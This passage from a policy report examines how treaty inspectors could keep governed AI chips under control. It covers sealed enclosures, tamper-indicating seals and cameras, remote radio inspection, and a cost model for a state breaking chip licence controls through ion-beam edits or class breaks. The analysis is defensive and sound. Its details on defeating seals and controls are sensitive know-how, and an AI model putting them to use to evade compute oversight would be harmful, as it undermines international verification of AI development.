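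A rival could exploit a sensitive alarm too. If overheating destroyed the chips, a saboteur could ruin a data centre by stopping its cooling pumps. A sensible design would respond in stages. Abnormal heat or a power cut would only pause the chip, a sensor reading that might indicate a breach would erase keys that inspectors could later replace, and only a clear breach of the enclosure wall would destroy anything. Erasing the keys must also stop the chip from computing, or an attacker could keep using the chip by keeping every reading ambiguous.

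### Getting the heat out

O'Gara and colleagues note that an AI chip's enclosure must let heat out without weakening the security boundary. NVIDIA's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts. Götte and Scheuermann calculated how much heat could pass through the resin around a conventional security module. The flow through a wall is

*P* = *kA*Δ*T*/*d*

where *k* is how well the material conducts heat, *A* is the area, Δ*T* is the temperature difference and *d* is the thickness. A patch of heat-conducting resin 5 cm square and 5 mm thick, with a difference of 60°C, passes only 30 watts. An ordinary processor cooler could in theory remove 600 watts with the same difference.

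For 1,200 watts, the resin would need 40 times the area, or a square about 32 cm on each side. That would fit in a server, but the heat would first have to spread evenly across the wall, which would probably require liquid circulating inside.

A designer could instead put a very thin security layer between the chip and its cooler, if the layer conducted heat extremely well, or could pipe coolant through the enclosure. Water that warms by 10°C would have to flow at about 1.7 litres a minute to remove 1,200 watts. At one metre a second, this flow needs a pipe 6 mm wide, which is 20 times the width of the hole that a good mesh should detect. The pipe's metal wall separates the water from the electronics, but an attacker could drill through it from inside the pipe, so the mesh or some other sensor has to cover the pipe as well.

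*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a sealed loop of liquid that passes its heat to the owner's coolant at the enclosure wall. Nothing would flow through the wall, but nobody could repair a pump inside if it failed. For air cooling, the paper suggests forcing the air through metal-coated foam, which would block any straight path for a tool, and using radio sensors to check the foam's shape. Götte and Scheuermann's moving mesh can have gaps for air because each part of the mesh only has to sweep past the computer once per turn.

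Power and data have to cross the wall too. Supplying 1,200 watts at 50 volts takes 24 amps, which requires thick conductors. These need filters so that the owner cannot infer secrets from the power use. Data leaving the enclosure needs encryption. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that, on an H100, encrypting all the traffic on NVIDIA's fast links between GPUs would take computing work equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity. Encrypting all traffic to high-bandwidth memory would take about 11%, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the same enclosure. Dedicated circuits could reduce both figures.

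### Repairs and the size of the box

Meta's training of Llama 3, a large language model, gives a rough historical measure of how often hardware fails. In a 54-day period, the run on 16,384 H100 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta blamed faulty GPUs for 148 of the stoppages and their high-bandwidth memory for another 72. That comes to

(220 × 365)/(16,384 × 54) ≈ 0.09

faults per GPU per year. Newer hardware may do better or worse, and many faults clear after a restart, so this probably overstates how often someone would have to open an enclosure. Even so, it shows how much the size of the enclosure matters:

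| Boundary | Accelerators inside | GPU faults a year at the Llama 3 rate | What crosses the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One accelerator | 1 | 0.09 | Heat or coolant, power, all network traffic |
| Server tray | 4 | 0.4 | Coolant, power, links to other trays |
| Rack | 72 | 6.5 | Coolant, power, links to other racks |
| Building | 40,000 | 3,600 | People, spare parts, power, cooling, outside network |

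A sealed rack would have a GPU fault about every eight weeks. The owner could install spare GPUs at the start and leave dead ones in place. If every fault were permanent, about 50 of the 72 GPUs would still work after four years. If only a quarter of faults were permanent, about 66 would still work. This approach suits racks in which switches connect all the GPUs. It is harder for systems such as Google's, where each chip passes data to its neighbours, because a dead chip breaks the links through it. A failed pump or power supply could also stop the entire rack.

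With one accelerator in each enclosure, a technician can replace the sealed unit without opening it, and an attacker gains only one accelerator from each successful break-in, rather than the 72 in a rack. But a standard tray or rack is easier to enclose than a particular chip, and the same design could fit several manufacturers' hardware. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA encrypts the links in its Vera Rubin rack. This makes smaller enclosures more practical because the cables between them no longer have to be sealed inside.

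An enclosure that opens for repairs must distinguish a technician from an intruder. Götte and Scheuermann propose a signed maintenance token that lets a trusted person switch off one device during a set period. Their device also has a secret identity that it would lose in a break-in, so the operator can check that it still has this identity after the repair. Witnesses could also attend the repair. If a state owned the chips, the other parties to the treaty would want to issue the tokens and choose some of the witnesses.

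Some proposals treat the building as the enclosure. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on guards, access controls and inspection to ensure devices are wired correctly, and would work with existing AI hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* combines attestation across a data centre with access controls and security cameras that outsiders could check. These measures make repairs much easier and can expose a covert adversary, but they would not stop a government that sent in soldiers. For treaty enforcement, it looks better to seal each accelerator and its cooler in an enclosure and use the guarded building as a second layer.

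### Prototypes for AI hardware

The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), an early study of sealed AI chips, has a chapter on secure enclosures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) cites more recent work by Happel on tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators. Nobody appears to have published tests of a complete enclosure around a current accelerator, with the sensors, disabling mechanism and cooling working together. The public experiments test individual parts, mostly on small computers or ordinary servers.

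*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years. It treats an enclosure that could stop a state attacking openly as a separate project, which governments with classified knowledge might be better placed to assess. It concludes that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but that the cost for each additional device is hard to estimate.

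## Can seals and cameras show that someone broke in?

A treaty that only has to expose cheating may not need an enclosure that destroys the chip when someone tampers with it. It might be enough to put a seal on each server and check it later, a method nuclear inspectors have used since the 1960s. But in the best-known public tests of seals, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory found ways to defeat all 244 designs it studied closely. A practised person could defeat half of them in 43 seconds or less each.

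### A seal is a procedure

A seal is meant to show that someone broke in, not to keep them out. Roger Johnston, who led the Los Alamos team, writes in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2005) that to defeat a seal, an attacker has to remove it and then put it back, or fit a counterfeit, without being detected. Cutting the seal off does not count, because the inspector will see that it is gone.

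A seal therefore works only as part of a routine:

1. Each seal has a mark that is hard to copy, such as a pattern of random scratches.
2. The inspectors photograph the mark and keep the picture where the host cannot change it.
3. Someone the inspectors trust closes the container and attaches the seal.
4. An inspector later examines the container, the wire and the seal, and compares the mark with the picture.

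Johnston's team counted at least 105 kinds of attack on seals, several of which don't require tampering with the attached seal. An attacker can plant a defect in the seal before anyone uses it, alter the stored record, fool the electronic reader, or leave the door slightly open when the seal goes on. Attackers can also make counterfeits with parts from carelessly discarded seals.

### What nuclear inspectors use

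The IAEA uses several kinds of seal. Reflective-particle tags also rely on a random mark, but they only identify an object and do not hold anything shut.

| Device | Unique mark | Sign of interference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metal cap seal on a wire loop | Scratches and solder smears inside the cap | Damaged wire, or marks that do not match |
| COBRA fibre-optic loop | Pattern of light from the fibre ends | Changed pattern |
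| EOSS electronic seal on a fibre-optic loop | Secret keys | Logged opening, or erased keys |
| Ultrasonic bolt | Random arrangement of metal discs | Broken pin inside the bolt |
| Reflective-particle tag | Random speckle of mineral particles in acrylic | Changed speckle |

The metal cap is the most common seal. Inspectors verify about 20,000 a year, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, but they have to remove each one and take it to headquarters to check it. That delay would matter more for AI than for nuclear material, since DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days.

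The electronic seal sends a pulse of light around its fibre loop about every 125 milliseconds and records the time of any break. The IAEA knew of no way to splice the fibre between pulses. A fine wire mesh lines the housing, and the seal erases its keys if someone opens the housing.

None of these seals protects the rest of the container. If the host cuts through the back of a cabinet and repairs the hole, the seal on the door stays intact. Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013) describes this problem as neglected and raises the question of how inspectors can verify a container they do not own. An ordinary server rack would be a particularly bad container because it has ventilated doors and openings for cables.

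Cameras cover the time between visits. The interval between pictures must be shorter than the least time someone would need to remove the material, and it takes at least two pictures to show which way an object moved. The IAEA's newer cameras keep their sensitive electronics in a sealed core and use cryptography to protect the images from alteration.

Richter (2008), in *Containment and Surveillance*, stresses that seals and cameras can only give indications of cheating, and that they complement the counting of nuclear material. With governed chips, too, a broken seal would point inspectors to the chips they should examine, but it wouldn't show that anyone had altered them.

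### 244 seals, all defeated

*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) reported the Los Alamos team's 132 successful attacks on 94 seals. The attacks took 4.3 minutes on average. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) expanded the results to 393 attacks on 244 seals. The fastest attack on each seal took 1.4 minutes on average. Tools and supplies cost $78 on average, and repeating the attack on another seal of the same design cost 62 cents.

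These times are for one well-practised person working alone with simple tools, and they exclude the time spent practising, though the team took a median of only 12 minutes to think of an attack. Spending more on a seal hardly helped, as each extra dollar added 0.3 seconds to the attack.

The sample included 46 seals in use for nuclear safeguards, according to *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006), but the published figures do not show how each one performed. Johnston also concluded that expensive electronic seals were not much better than cheap mechanical ones, partly because inspectors trusted the seal reader even when they could see damage. This conclusion may rest on few examples, because only six seals were electronic when the collection had 198, according to *Towards Better Tamper and Intrusion Detection* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2003).

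The evidence that the attacks would have fooled a real inspector is also uneven. The team proved this in rigorous blind tests for only 7% of the 393 attacks. For another 7%, it used informal tests. For 52%, the seal's users or inspectors agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. For the remaining 34%, the team relied on its own judgment.

A more careful inspection would have caught many of these attacks. Johnston and Garcia (2002), in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, graded 289 attacks by how thorough an inspection they could survive. For about 15%, they could not think of any method that would reveal the attack, even in a forensic laboratory. Some known method could expose each of the rest, although a state would presumably do neater work than a few people with $78 of supplies.

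The most useful finding for a treaty is that 60% of the 393 attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, and another 27% had feasible but harder ones. Most of the cheap countermeasures changed how people attached or checked the seal. Inspectors are much harder to fool when they have a genuine seal for comparison and have seen examples of attacked ones.

Johnston also argued that ordinary seals have a basic flaw, because they must store the evidence of an opening until the inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to erase it. The team's "anti-evidence" seals instead start with a secret and erase it when someone opens the container. The inspector later checks for the secret, and a counterfeiter has one chance in 4.3 billion of guessing a four-byte value. The parts for one prototype cost less than $8.

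A state laboratory might read the secret in one of these seals before the seal could erase it, as Mitard's team did with a chip. Enclosures that erase their keys have the same weakness.

### The newer seals

In 2020 the IAEA published about 40 requirements for a seal to replace the metal cap, and in 2022 it presented the new seal. The IAEA says inspectors can check it on site with a handheld device. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, expected field checks to make inspectors' work more timely. Replacing the metal cap also improves security, because adversaries had more than 50 years to study it.

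The IAEA has an independent body look for weaknesses in its seals. There does not seem to be a public test of the new seal comparable to the Los Alamos work, so it is hard to know how much better it is.

Sandia's experimental Puck seal shows why progress is slow. Coloured beads inside it turn black when air gets in, which makes tampering obvious. White, Parada and colleagues made 83 of the seals for testing (*Puck Passive Loop Seal*, 2024). One turned black without any tampering, and four more did so when the researchers threaded the wire through. The seals also darkened with age, and after three or four months some looked tampered with. The researchers traced the ageing to the soft plugs around the wire, but none of the design changes they tried with plugs fixed it.

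### Checking a room by radio

Inspectors can also check a whole room from far away without trusting any equipment inside it. *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of this in a 6-metre-long steel container holding empty drums, two antennas and 20 small motorised mirrors.

The signal between the antennas changes when something inside moves, as in the radio test on a server case, but here it also depends on how each mirror points. During one visit, the inspector sets the mirrors to many random combinations, records the signal for each, and keeps the list secret. After leaving, the inspector sends the host a combination from the list every minute or so, and the host must quickly send back the matching signal. The inspector uses each combination only once.

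The signals remained recognisable over four weeks of measurements. Moving one drum by about a millimetre changed the signal detectably, and moving it by 7.5 millimetres changed the signal as much as removing the drum.

Recording all the answers in advance would take the host about 15 billion years. Each of the 20 mirrors has at least eight positions that the system can tell apart, which gives at least 8^20, or about 10^18, combinations, and each takes 0.4 seconds to measure.

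A more practical attack is to train a neural network to predict the answers. The researchers tried this with up to 1.28 million measurements, and it failed against 16 or more mirrors. But they estimated from the trend that 11 million measurements would break the 20-mirror system. A host could collect that many in about eight weeks while answering every question honestly, and then empty the room, so protection for a year would need more mirrors.

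It would also need a longer secret list. One question a minute for a year is 525,600 questions, which would take about two and a half days to record at the start. The room would have to stay stable for much longer than the four weeks tested.

The method is a poor fit for a working data centre, although Tobisch and colleagues mention data centres as a possible use. Technicians walk around and replace parts, and each replacement could change the room's signal enough to require another visit. The method looks much better for chips that a state has agreed to switch off and store. It should detect the removal of a rack, though the experiment does not show that it would detect a fine probe inside one.

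### Ten repairs a day

In a working data centre, inspectors first have to decide what to seal. A seal on each server tray could reveal an attempt to fit a spying board to the memory or a glitching circuit to the accelerator. Rack doors, unused network ports, stores of spare parts and the cameras also need seals. None of these seals would reveal an attack that used only software, like the one on AMD's Milan processors.

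Repairs make AI chips much harder to keep sealed than a drum of uranium. At the fault rate seen during Llama 3's training, a building with 40,000 GPUs would have about 3,600 GPU faults a year, or ten a day. Fans, cables and power supplies fail too.

If every GPU fault meant opening a seal, technicians would open about ten a day, whether the seals were on racks or trays. But opening a rack exposes 72 GPUs, while opening a tray exposes four. Each GPU would be exposed about 6.5 times a year with rack seals and about once every three years with tray seals. Tray seals are therefore better, although the building would need 10,000 of them instead of about 560. For comparison, the IAEA had 24,800 seals installed at nuclear facilities worldwide around 2020, according to the American Nuclear Society.

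Someone has to replace the seal after each repair. Sweden faces a similar problem at its planned repository for nuclear waste, where seals will be put on casks and taken off about once a day for decades. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), it would be too great a burden for IAEA inspectors to handle every seal. The alternative is to let the operator's staff do it.

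Letting the operator's staff install seals is risky when the operator is the suspect. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) warn in *Nuclear safeguards and security* that host staff can easily leave a seal not quite closed or swap it by sleight of hand, and that few seals are designed with a dishonest installer in mind. For AI, resident inspectors seem better. The chips in a large data center would cost around a billion dollars, so a few inspectors who handled ten seals a day would add little to the cost. Getting the host to let them live there is a bigger obstacle.

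Seals can look suspicious even when nobody has tampered with them. According to Johnston and colleagues, about 2% of inspected seals are ambiguous, with a range of 0.1% to 5%. The causes include manufacturing defects, wear, accidental damage and mistakes by inspectors. If inspectors checked 10,000 tray seals once a year, they would find about 200 ambiguous ones. No government would accuse another of breaking a treaty because of an ambiguous seal, so the parties need to agree beforehand on how to respond to one, such as by examining the four GPUs in the tray.

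### Records, cameras and the host

The reference pictures matter as much as the seals, because an insider could make a counterfeit seal pass inspection by replacing the picture of the real seal with a picture of the counterfeit. In 2005, Johnston and colleagues criticised the IAEA for doing little or no background checking of its staff. Under a treaty between rivals, each side could keep its own signed copy of every picture. Even the host could have a copy, because seeing a random pattern does not make it easy to reproduce. But the host must never see the secrets in anti-evidence seals.

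A camera in the host's building depends on the host for light, power and a network connection. The host could turn off the lights, put something in front of the lens, replay old pictures or interrupt the data link. The IAEA's countermeasures include battery-powered lamps and a laser rangefinder that detects objects placed close to the lens, though the rangefinder was still in development when the agency's guide appeared. Signing and dating each picture inside the camera protects against replays, as long as the host cannot change the camera's clock. The camera should not get the time from civilian GPS signals, which the Los Alamos team faked with equipment that anyone could buy or rent.

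A host can easily block an alarm, so Johnston and colleagues prefer a regular secret "All OK" signal, much like the one proposed for sealed accelerators. The host can still blame a missing signal on a broken cable, so the camera should also store its pictures locally and have its own battery. One IAEA system could run for about 48 hours without outside power.

This makes the camera another device that a state laboratory might attack. Anyone who extracted its signing key could sign fake pictures. But a camera gives off little heat, so it is much easier than an accelerator to put inside a fully meshed enclosure.

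Sandia National Laboratories notes that cameras work best in storage areas where little happens. In a building with ten repairs a day, a picture of a technician opening a tray is normal and may not show what the technician did inside. Baker and colleagues list cameras at AI data centres among the less robust measures that could supplement their six main layers of verification.

The host will also want to limit what the cameras record, because pictures could reveal screens, cabling, the layout of the cluster and the faces of staff. The inspectors could point the cameras only at rack doors, take pictures only when a door opens, and keep the pictures in a jointly sealed store unless a seal looked suspicious. This would protect secrets, but nobody would review most of the pictures, and an intruder could stay outside the cameras' narrow view.

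Operators also worry about the data link, because inspectors with remote access to their cameras might reach other systems, including those that hold an AI company's model weights. An "All OK" signal is easier to accept because it travels one way at a few bits a minute, or less than a megabyte a year. Live video would need a far larger channel. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes cameras that third parties could access, but notes that an agreement can't require them until precise standards exist.

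### One seal or ten thousand

At the average Los Alamos speed, one person could defeat 10,000 seals in 233 hours, or about six working weeks, for $6,200 in supplies. Seals therefore add almost no time or expense to tampering. Their value depends on whether the state can defeat them without leaving a mark.

An attacker in a laboratory can throw away a failed attempt and try again, but a clumsy attempt in the data centre damages a seal that is already in the inspectors' records. If one attempt in 1,000 left a visible mark, 10,000 attempts would leave about ten marks. The Los Alamos team did not publish such a rate, and the rate for a well-trained state team might be much lower.

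The state could also explain the damaged seals by claiming that the trays had needed repair, and ten extra repairs would not stand out among 3,600. Inspectors should therefore keep the removed seals and the supposedly faulty parts, and check that the parts are faulty.

These odds help only against attacks that sometimes go wrong. If an attack leaves no trace that inspectors can find, it works on every seal of that design (a "class break"), and 10,000 of them are no better than one. Adding a second seal of a different design would help more. Inspectors could also store old seals and re-examine them as detection methods improve, so a state could never be certain that its tampering would stay hidden.

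Field conditions could favour either the inspectors or the state. Johnston and Garcia found that organisations often sent their best inspectors to tests, where they were unusually alert, so everyday inspectors may miss more. The host also owns the building and can rehearse there for years. But after opening the seal, the state would still have to disable the chip's licence restrictions. If that took a laboratory a week per chip, the state would have to do the work inside the tray or leave a convincing substitute in the slot, and repeat this thousands of times between inspections.

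## What would it cost to break one chip, or a million?

Nobody appears to have published a well-founded estimate of what it would cost to free a governed AI chip from its licence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls the cost for each additional device difficult to estimate, and Ansari notes that on-chip metering has no working prototype to test. But smartcard evaluators have a method for comparing attacks, and many laboratories publish their prices, so we can work out which assumptions matter. Under one set of assumptions, a state would pay $500 million to free a single chip, nearly all of it to develop the attack. If it attacked 100,000 chips one at a time, it would pay about $20,000 for each chip it freed, and a class break would cut this to $5,000.

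### How evaluators score an attack

Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, evaluators give each attack on a smartcard a point score called its attack potential, which is higher for harder attacks. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, sets out the rules. Evaluators were still using the same scale in May 2026, according to the industry standards body GlobalPlatform (2026).

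The points depend on the time, expertise, confidential design information, equipment and number of chips an attack needs. An attack that needs special samples, such as chips with some defences switched off, gets extra points. Evaluators add one score for finding the attack to another for repeating it on a different chip with written instructions. A chip's rating depends on the easiest attack evaluators can find.

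Thiebeauld (2015) gives the example of an attacker who uses power analysis to extract an AES key from a secure chip:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Less than a month (3) | Less than a day (3) |
| Expertise | Expert (5) | Proficient (2) |
| Design information | Critical (6) | Public (0) |
| Chips needed | Fewer than 10 (0) | Fewer than 10 (0) |
| Equipment | Specialised (3) | Specialised (4) |
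| Total | 17 | 9 |

The attack scores 26 points. On the 2025 scale, a score of 16 to 20 is rated Basic, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. If nobody found an easier attack, this chip would be rated resistant to attackers of Moderate potential.

Six of the 26 points are for design information that only a few teams at the manufacturer are allowed to see. A state that had helped design the chip would already have this information. Without those points the attack scores 20, and the chip's rating falls to Basic, the lowest on the scale.

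For governed chips, the method's biggest weakness is that it adds the score for finding an attack to the score for repeating it. If attackers extract a master key that every chip shares, repeating the attack adds no points. But finding the attack can score up to 32 points even without special samples, which is enough for a High rating. A chip could therefore get the top rating even though one successful attack would let attackers bypass the controls on every chip of that model.

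The scale's upper limit is also well below what a state can do. An attack gets the same score for time whether it takes five months or two years. ENISA expects a laboratory to spend about three person-months testing a new chip, while the draft SL5 standard assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people working for years.

ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) describes a related method for electronics in sealed boxes. It adds as many as nine points if the attacker needs long access to the device and someone might notice. An attack by a state in its own building, with no inspectors, would get none of these points.

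### What tools and skills cost

Companies can easily rent a focused ion beam from a university laboratory. Utah Nanofab's *Electron Microscopy & Surface Analysis Lab Rates* (2025) lists one at $138 an hour, rising to $144 in April 2026. Overnight use is half price. For industrial users, Clemson University's *Billing Rates* lists $175 an hour and Georgia Tech charges $236. NC State charges outside users $263, and the University of North Texas charges up to $327, or $491 with staff assistance.

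Utah Nanofab's *Industry User Rates* lists professional technical support at another $144 an hour. Eight hours with a machine and a specialist would therefore cost from about $2,300 in Utah to $3,900 in North Texas. These machines are general research instruments, and editing a 5 nm chip might need a better one.

A state would probably buy its own machines. In March 2026, the US standards agency agreed to pay up to $4.5 million for an ion beam combined with an electron microscope (HigherGov, 2026). A US health agency paid about $1.8 million for another type in 2025 (GovContractFinder, 2025). If the $4.5 million machine ran for 8,000 hours a year for six years, it would cost about $93 an hour before staff and repairs. Some governments already have such equipment. A US defence laboratory uses an ion beam for reverse engineering and failure analysis, among other work (G2Xchange, *Helios NanoLab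 660*).

Commercial reverse engineering is also fairly cheap for small circuits. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* reports that firms in China charged 30 cents a gate, which comes to $30,000 for a smartcard with 100,000 gates. At four transistors a gate, an H100 has about 20 billion gates, so reverse engineering the whole chip would cost $6 billion. But one of Petrie's security blocks has about 10,000 gates and would cost $3,000. Firms would presumably charge more for a modern process than for a smartcard, but the state would need to pay only once for each design.

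Past attacks give some idea of the time and money needed to develop a break. In 2007 Anderson wrote that defeating a good smartcard could take a year and over a million dollars, with no certainty of success, but by 2019 expected the cost of cloning one to fall to tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps thousands. Companies that wanted to sell unlicensed accessories for Sony's PlayStation 2 spent several years and millions of dollars defeating its authentication chips. A governed accelerator should be harder to break than any of these. Even so, two researchers extracted the root secret from AMD's Milan processors, and hobbyists unlocked NVIDIA's mining card.

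### The cost per unlocked chip

Suppose a state attacks *N* chips. It spends *F* on developing the attack and *c* on the work for each chip. A share *s* of the chips survive and run without a licence. The rest are ruined, and each of them was worth *V*. The total cost is *F* + *Nc* + (1 − *s*)*NV*, and the state ends up with *sN* unlocked chips. Dividing the cost by the number of unlocked chips gives

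cost per unlocked chip = (*F*/*N* + *c* + (1 − *s*)*V*)/*s*

Nobody has measured these quantities for a governed chip, so the figures in this example are assumptions. Development costs $500 million, the state attacks 100,000 chips, the work costs $5,000 a chip, 80% of the chips survive, and each chip is worth $30,000. The cost per unlocked chip is then

($5,000 + $5,000 + $6,000)/0.8 = $20,000

The attack costs the state $1.6 billion in all, including the value of the 20,000 chips it ruins, and yields 80,000 unlocked chips. If the same development money produced a class break, with no work on each chip and no losses, the cost would be $5,000 a chip for all 100,000 chips, or $500 a chip for a million.

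The formula leaves out the price of the chips that survive, because the state already owns them. A state that had to buy its chips first would pay another $30,000 for each unlocked chip, for a total of $50,000 per chip.

If other countries stop issuing licences, an attack becomes cheaper as well as more tempting. A locked chip is almost worthless to its owner, so ruining it costs very little. With *V* at zero, the cost per unlocked chip falls from $20,000 to $12,500.

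### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Change to the example | Cost per unlocked chip |
| --- | --- |
| No change | $20,000 |
| State attacks 2,500 chips | $263,750 |
| State attacks 10,000 chips | $76,250 |
| State attacks 1 million chips | $14,375 |
| Development costs $5 billion | $76,250 |
| Work costs $50,000 a chip | $76,250 |
| Half the chips survive | $50,000 |
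| One chip in ten survives | $370,000 |

The cost of developing an attack matters a great deal to a state that wants a few thousand chips but very little to one that wants a million. At that larger scale, a tenfold increase in development cost, to $5 billion, would raise the cost per chip only from $14,375 to $20,000. To stop a very large attack, a designer therefore has to make each chip slow to unlock or easy to ruin in the attempt.

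The share of chips that survive the attack has the strongest effect on the cost per unlocked chip, because a low survival rate means more ruined chips and fewer unlocked ones to spread the cost over. ENISA treats a smartcard attack as impractical if repeating it takes more than about 500 chips. A state attacking an accelerator would probably give up long before it had used that many.

Petrie mainly considers a secret project with a $1 billion budget, which could spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 unlocked chips. Under the example's assumptions, the project would have to attack 12,500 chips to unlock that many, spending about $640 million.

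Petrie's 10,000 locks could make the attack too expensive. Suppose each edit takes an hour, costs $100 and succeeds with probability 0.9999. The work then costs $1 million a chip, and about 37% of the chips survive. Each unlocked chip would cost about $2.8 million, so 10,000 would cost $28 billion. If a faster machine could make each edit in a minute for the same hourly price, the cost would fall to about $147,000 per unlocked chip, which is still more than the project could afford, but by much less.

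The formula can't estimate how likely a class break is, which may matter more than anything in the table. Any estimate should therefore state how likely a class break seems and give its cost separately from that of the cheapest known physical attack, since averaging the two would hide the main risk.

### How long the work takes

Money alone doesn't settle whether an attack is worthwhile, because the chips are losing value while the state works on them. If unlocking takes eight hours a chip and the state has 50 machines that each run 8,000 hours a year, 100,000 chips will take

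(100,000 × 8)/(50 × 8,000) = 2 years

Fifty machines at the price the US standards agency paid would cost about $225 million. They would need 20 years to unlock a million chips, so finishing in one year would take 1,000 machines. For comparison, Thermo Fisher built its *Centrios Circuit Edit System*, a tool for editing chips, on a platform with more than 1,000 systems worldwide. A state unlocking a million chips in a year might therefore need as many machines as a large share of that platform's installed base, and people to run them day and night.

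But the state could use the chips it had already freed while it attacked the rest. With 50 machines, it could attack 2,500 chips in 18 days and free about 2,000, roughly the number that DeepSeek used to train V3. Each freed chip would cost $264,000, but a government that badly wanted one training run might pay that.

Delay reduces the value of a larger attack. Suppose the chips have four years of useful life left when the state begins, and it spends one year developing the attack and two years unlocking 100,000 chips. The average chip is unlocked after two years, when half its useful life is gone. Doubling the number of machines would save only six months for the average chip. Halving the development time would save just as much, but a state may find it harder to speed up research than to buy machines.

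ENISA suggests that an attack taking longer than three to five years is generally too slow to be useful, because issuers normally replace a generation of smartcards in that time. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of how long accelerators stay useful for the most advanced work after their successors launch. But not all of an attack's development time counts as protection, because a state could develop the attack secretly while still complying with a treaty, using a few chips it had reported as broken. Other countries would get their first warning when the state began unlocking chips in large numbers or openly left the treaty. For treaty enforcement, the time needed to unlock each chip and the number of available machines therefore matter more than the time needed to find the attack.

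The state might also avoid the cost of breaking new chips by using its older ones until chips with built-in controls displace ungoverned ones in the most advanced AI development. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that this would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work on the new chips.

### What AI could change

AI seems most likely to reduce the cost of development. Skilled reverse engineers are scarce, and they do much of their work on a computer. They turn images into circuit diagrams, work out what each group of gates does, read firmware and look for bugs. AI systems can already do much of this kind of work on ordinary software. In 2026 developers also used AI to help design signature hardware, and an attacker could use similar abilities to understand a circuit recovered from a chip.

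Attackers already use machine learning against hardware. An attacker can train a model on power measurements from a chip whose key is known, then use the model to find the key in another chip. ENISA requires evaluators to consider whether an attacker could train on a "sibling product", which shares features with the target but has weaker defences. Chipmakers often sell siblings, such as NVIDIA's mining card and the A100. Anderson also describes how Fatemeh Ganji, Shahin Tajik and Jean-Pierre Seifert used machine learning to model a type of physically unclonable function that was supposed to be unpredictable.

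This evidence doesn't show how much AI would reduce the cost of breaking an accelerator, but in the model, cheaper development saves smaller projects a larger share of their costs. If AI cut development from $500 million to $50 million, a state attacking 100,000 chips would pay $14,375 for each unlocked chip instead of $20,000, or 28% less. A project attacking 2,500 chips would pay $38,750 instead of $263,750, or 85% less. Cheaper development would therefore make these attacks affordable for smaller states and perhaps criminal groups.

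AI would have less effect on the physical work, since a better model doesn't make an ion beam cut faster. AI might help operators ruin fewer chips, and better automation could save time. Thermo Fisher lists machine automation among its plans for the circuit-editing tool.

The greater danger is that AI would make class breaks easier to find. A class break that took $50 million to develop would cost $500 a chip for 100,000 chips. Designers can use the same AI tools to look for bugs before manufacture, and they have the original design to work from. But they can't change the silicon after they sell it, while attackers can keep trying with each new AI model. A cost estimate made when a chip goes on sale may therefore be badly out of date within a year or two.

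### Paying people to find out

A bounty would be the simplest way to replace some of these assumptions with data. Raspberry Pi's $20,000 prize drew several successful attacks, including one that took months and another that used an instrument worth several hundred thousand dollars. The size of the prize was therefore a poor guide to the attackers' effort, partly because they also wanted recognition. A bounty for governed chips should require winners to report their hours, machine time and the number of chips they ruined.

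Most bounties reward only the first success, so they provide little information about the cost of repeating an attack. A paid test could measure that cost by having one team find an attack and another repeat it, a distinction Common Criteria also makes. The first team would get design documents, practice chips and samples with some defences switched off, to imitate a state that had helped with the design. If that team broke the chip for $10 million, *F* would be at most about $10 million for an attacker with the same information. A failure would be less informative, because a state might still succeed with $500 million.

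The second team would then follow the first team's instructions on 30 new chips. If 24 survived, the best estimate of *s* would be 0.8, but the true value could plausibly be between about 0.6 and 0.9. Under the example's other assumptions, that range would put the cost per unlocked chip between about $14,000 and $37,000. The 30 chips would cost $900,000, far less than a data centre. The team's times would also measure how quickly people sped up with practice.

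Anderson warns that a sensible vendor will choose the least demanding evaluation laboratory, so a regulator, or a rival state that depends on the chips, should choose the team instead and pay it a bonus for success. The study in the US Chip Security Act, which would estimate the cost of defeating the protections "at scale", could fund such a test. The sponsors could publish the costs and the survival rate but keep the instructions secret, much as European certification bodies keep detailed descriptions of attacks out of their public rules.

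Before a governed chip is finished, a manufacturer could put some of Petrie's security blocks on small test chips made on the same process as an accelerator, and a laboratory could try 10,000 edits on them. At an hour per edit and $100 an hour, this would cost about $1 million. If each edit succeeded with probability 0.999, about ten would fail, while at 0.9999 only about one would. The results would help show whether a state would ruin more than 20,000 accelerators for each one it freed, as the lower probability implies, or fewer than two, as the higher one does.

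## How likely are inspectors to catch tampering?

Inspectors can catch a state that has tampered with many of its chips by checking a random sample. If the state has altered 1% of its chips and the test always recognises an altered chip, checking 299 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the state has 40,000 chips or four million. That figure does not hold if the selection is not really random, the test misses altered chips, or the host presents different chips from the ones chosen. In 2026, US prosecutors alleged that a scheme had filled a warehouse with thousands of fake servers to fool inspectors.

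### The basic formula

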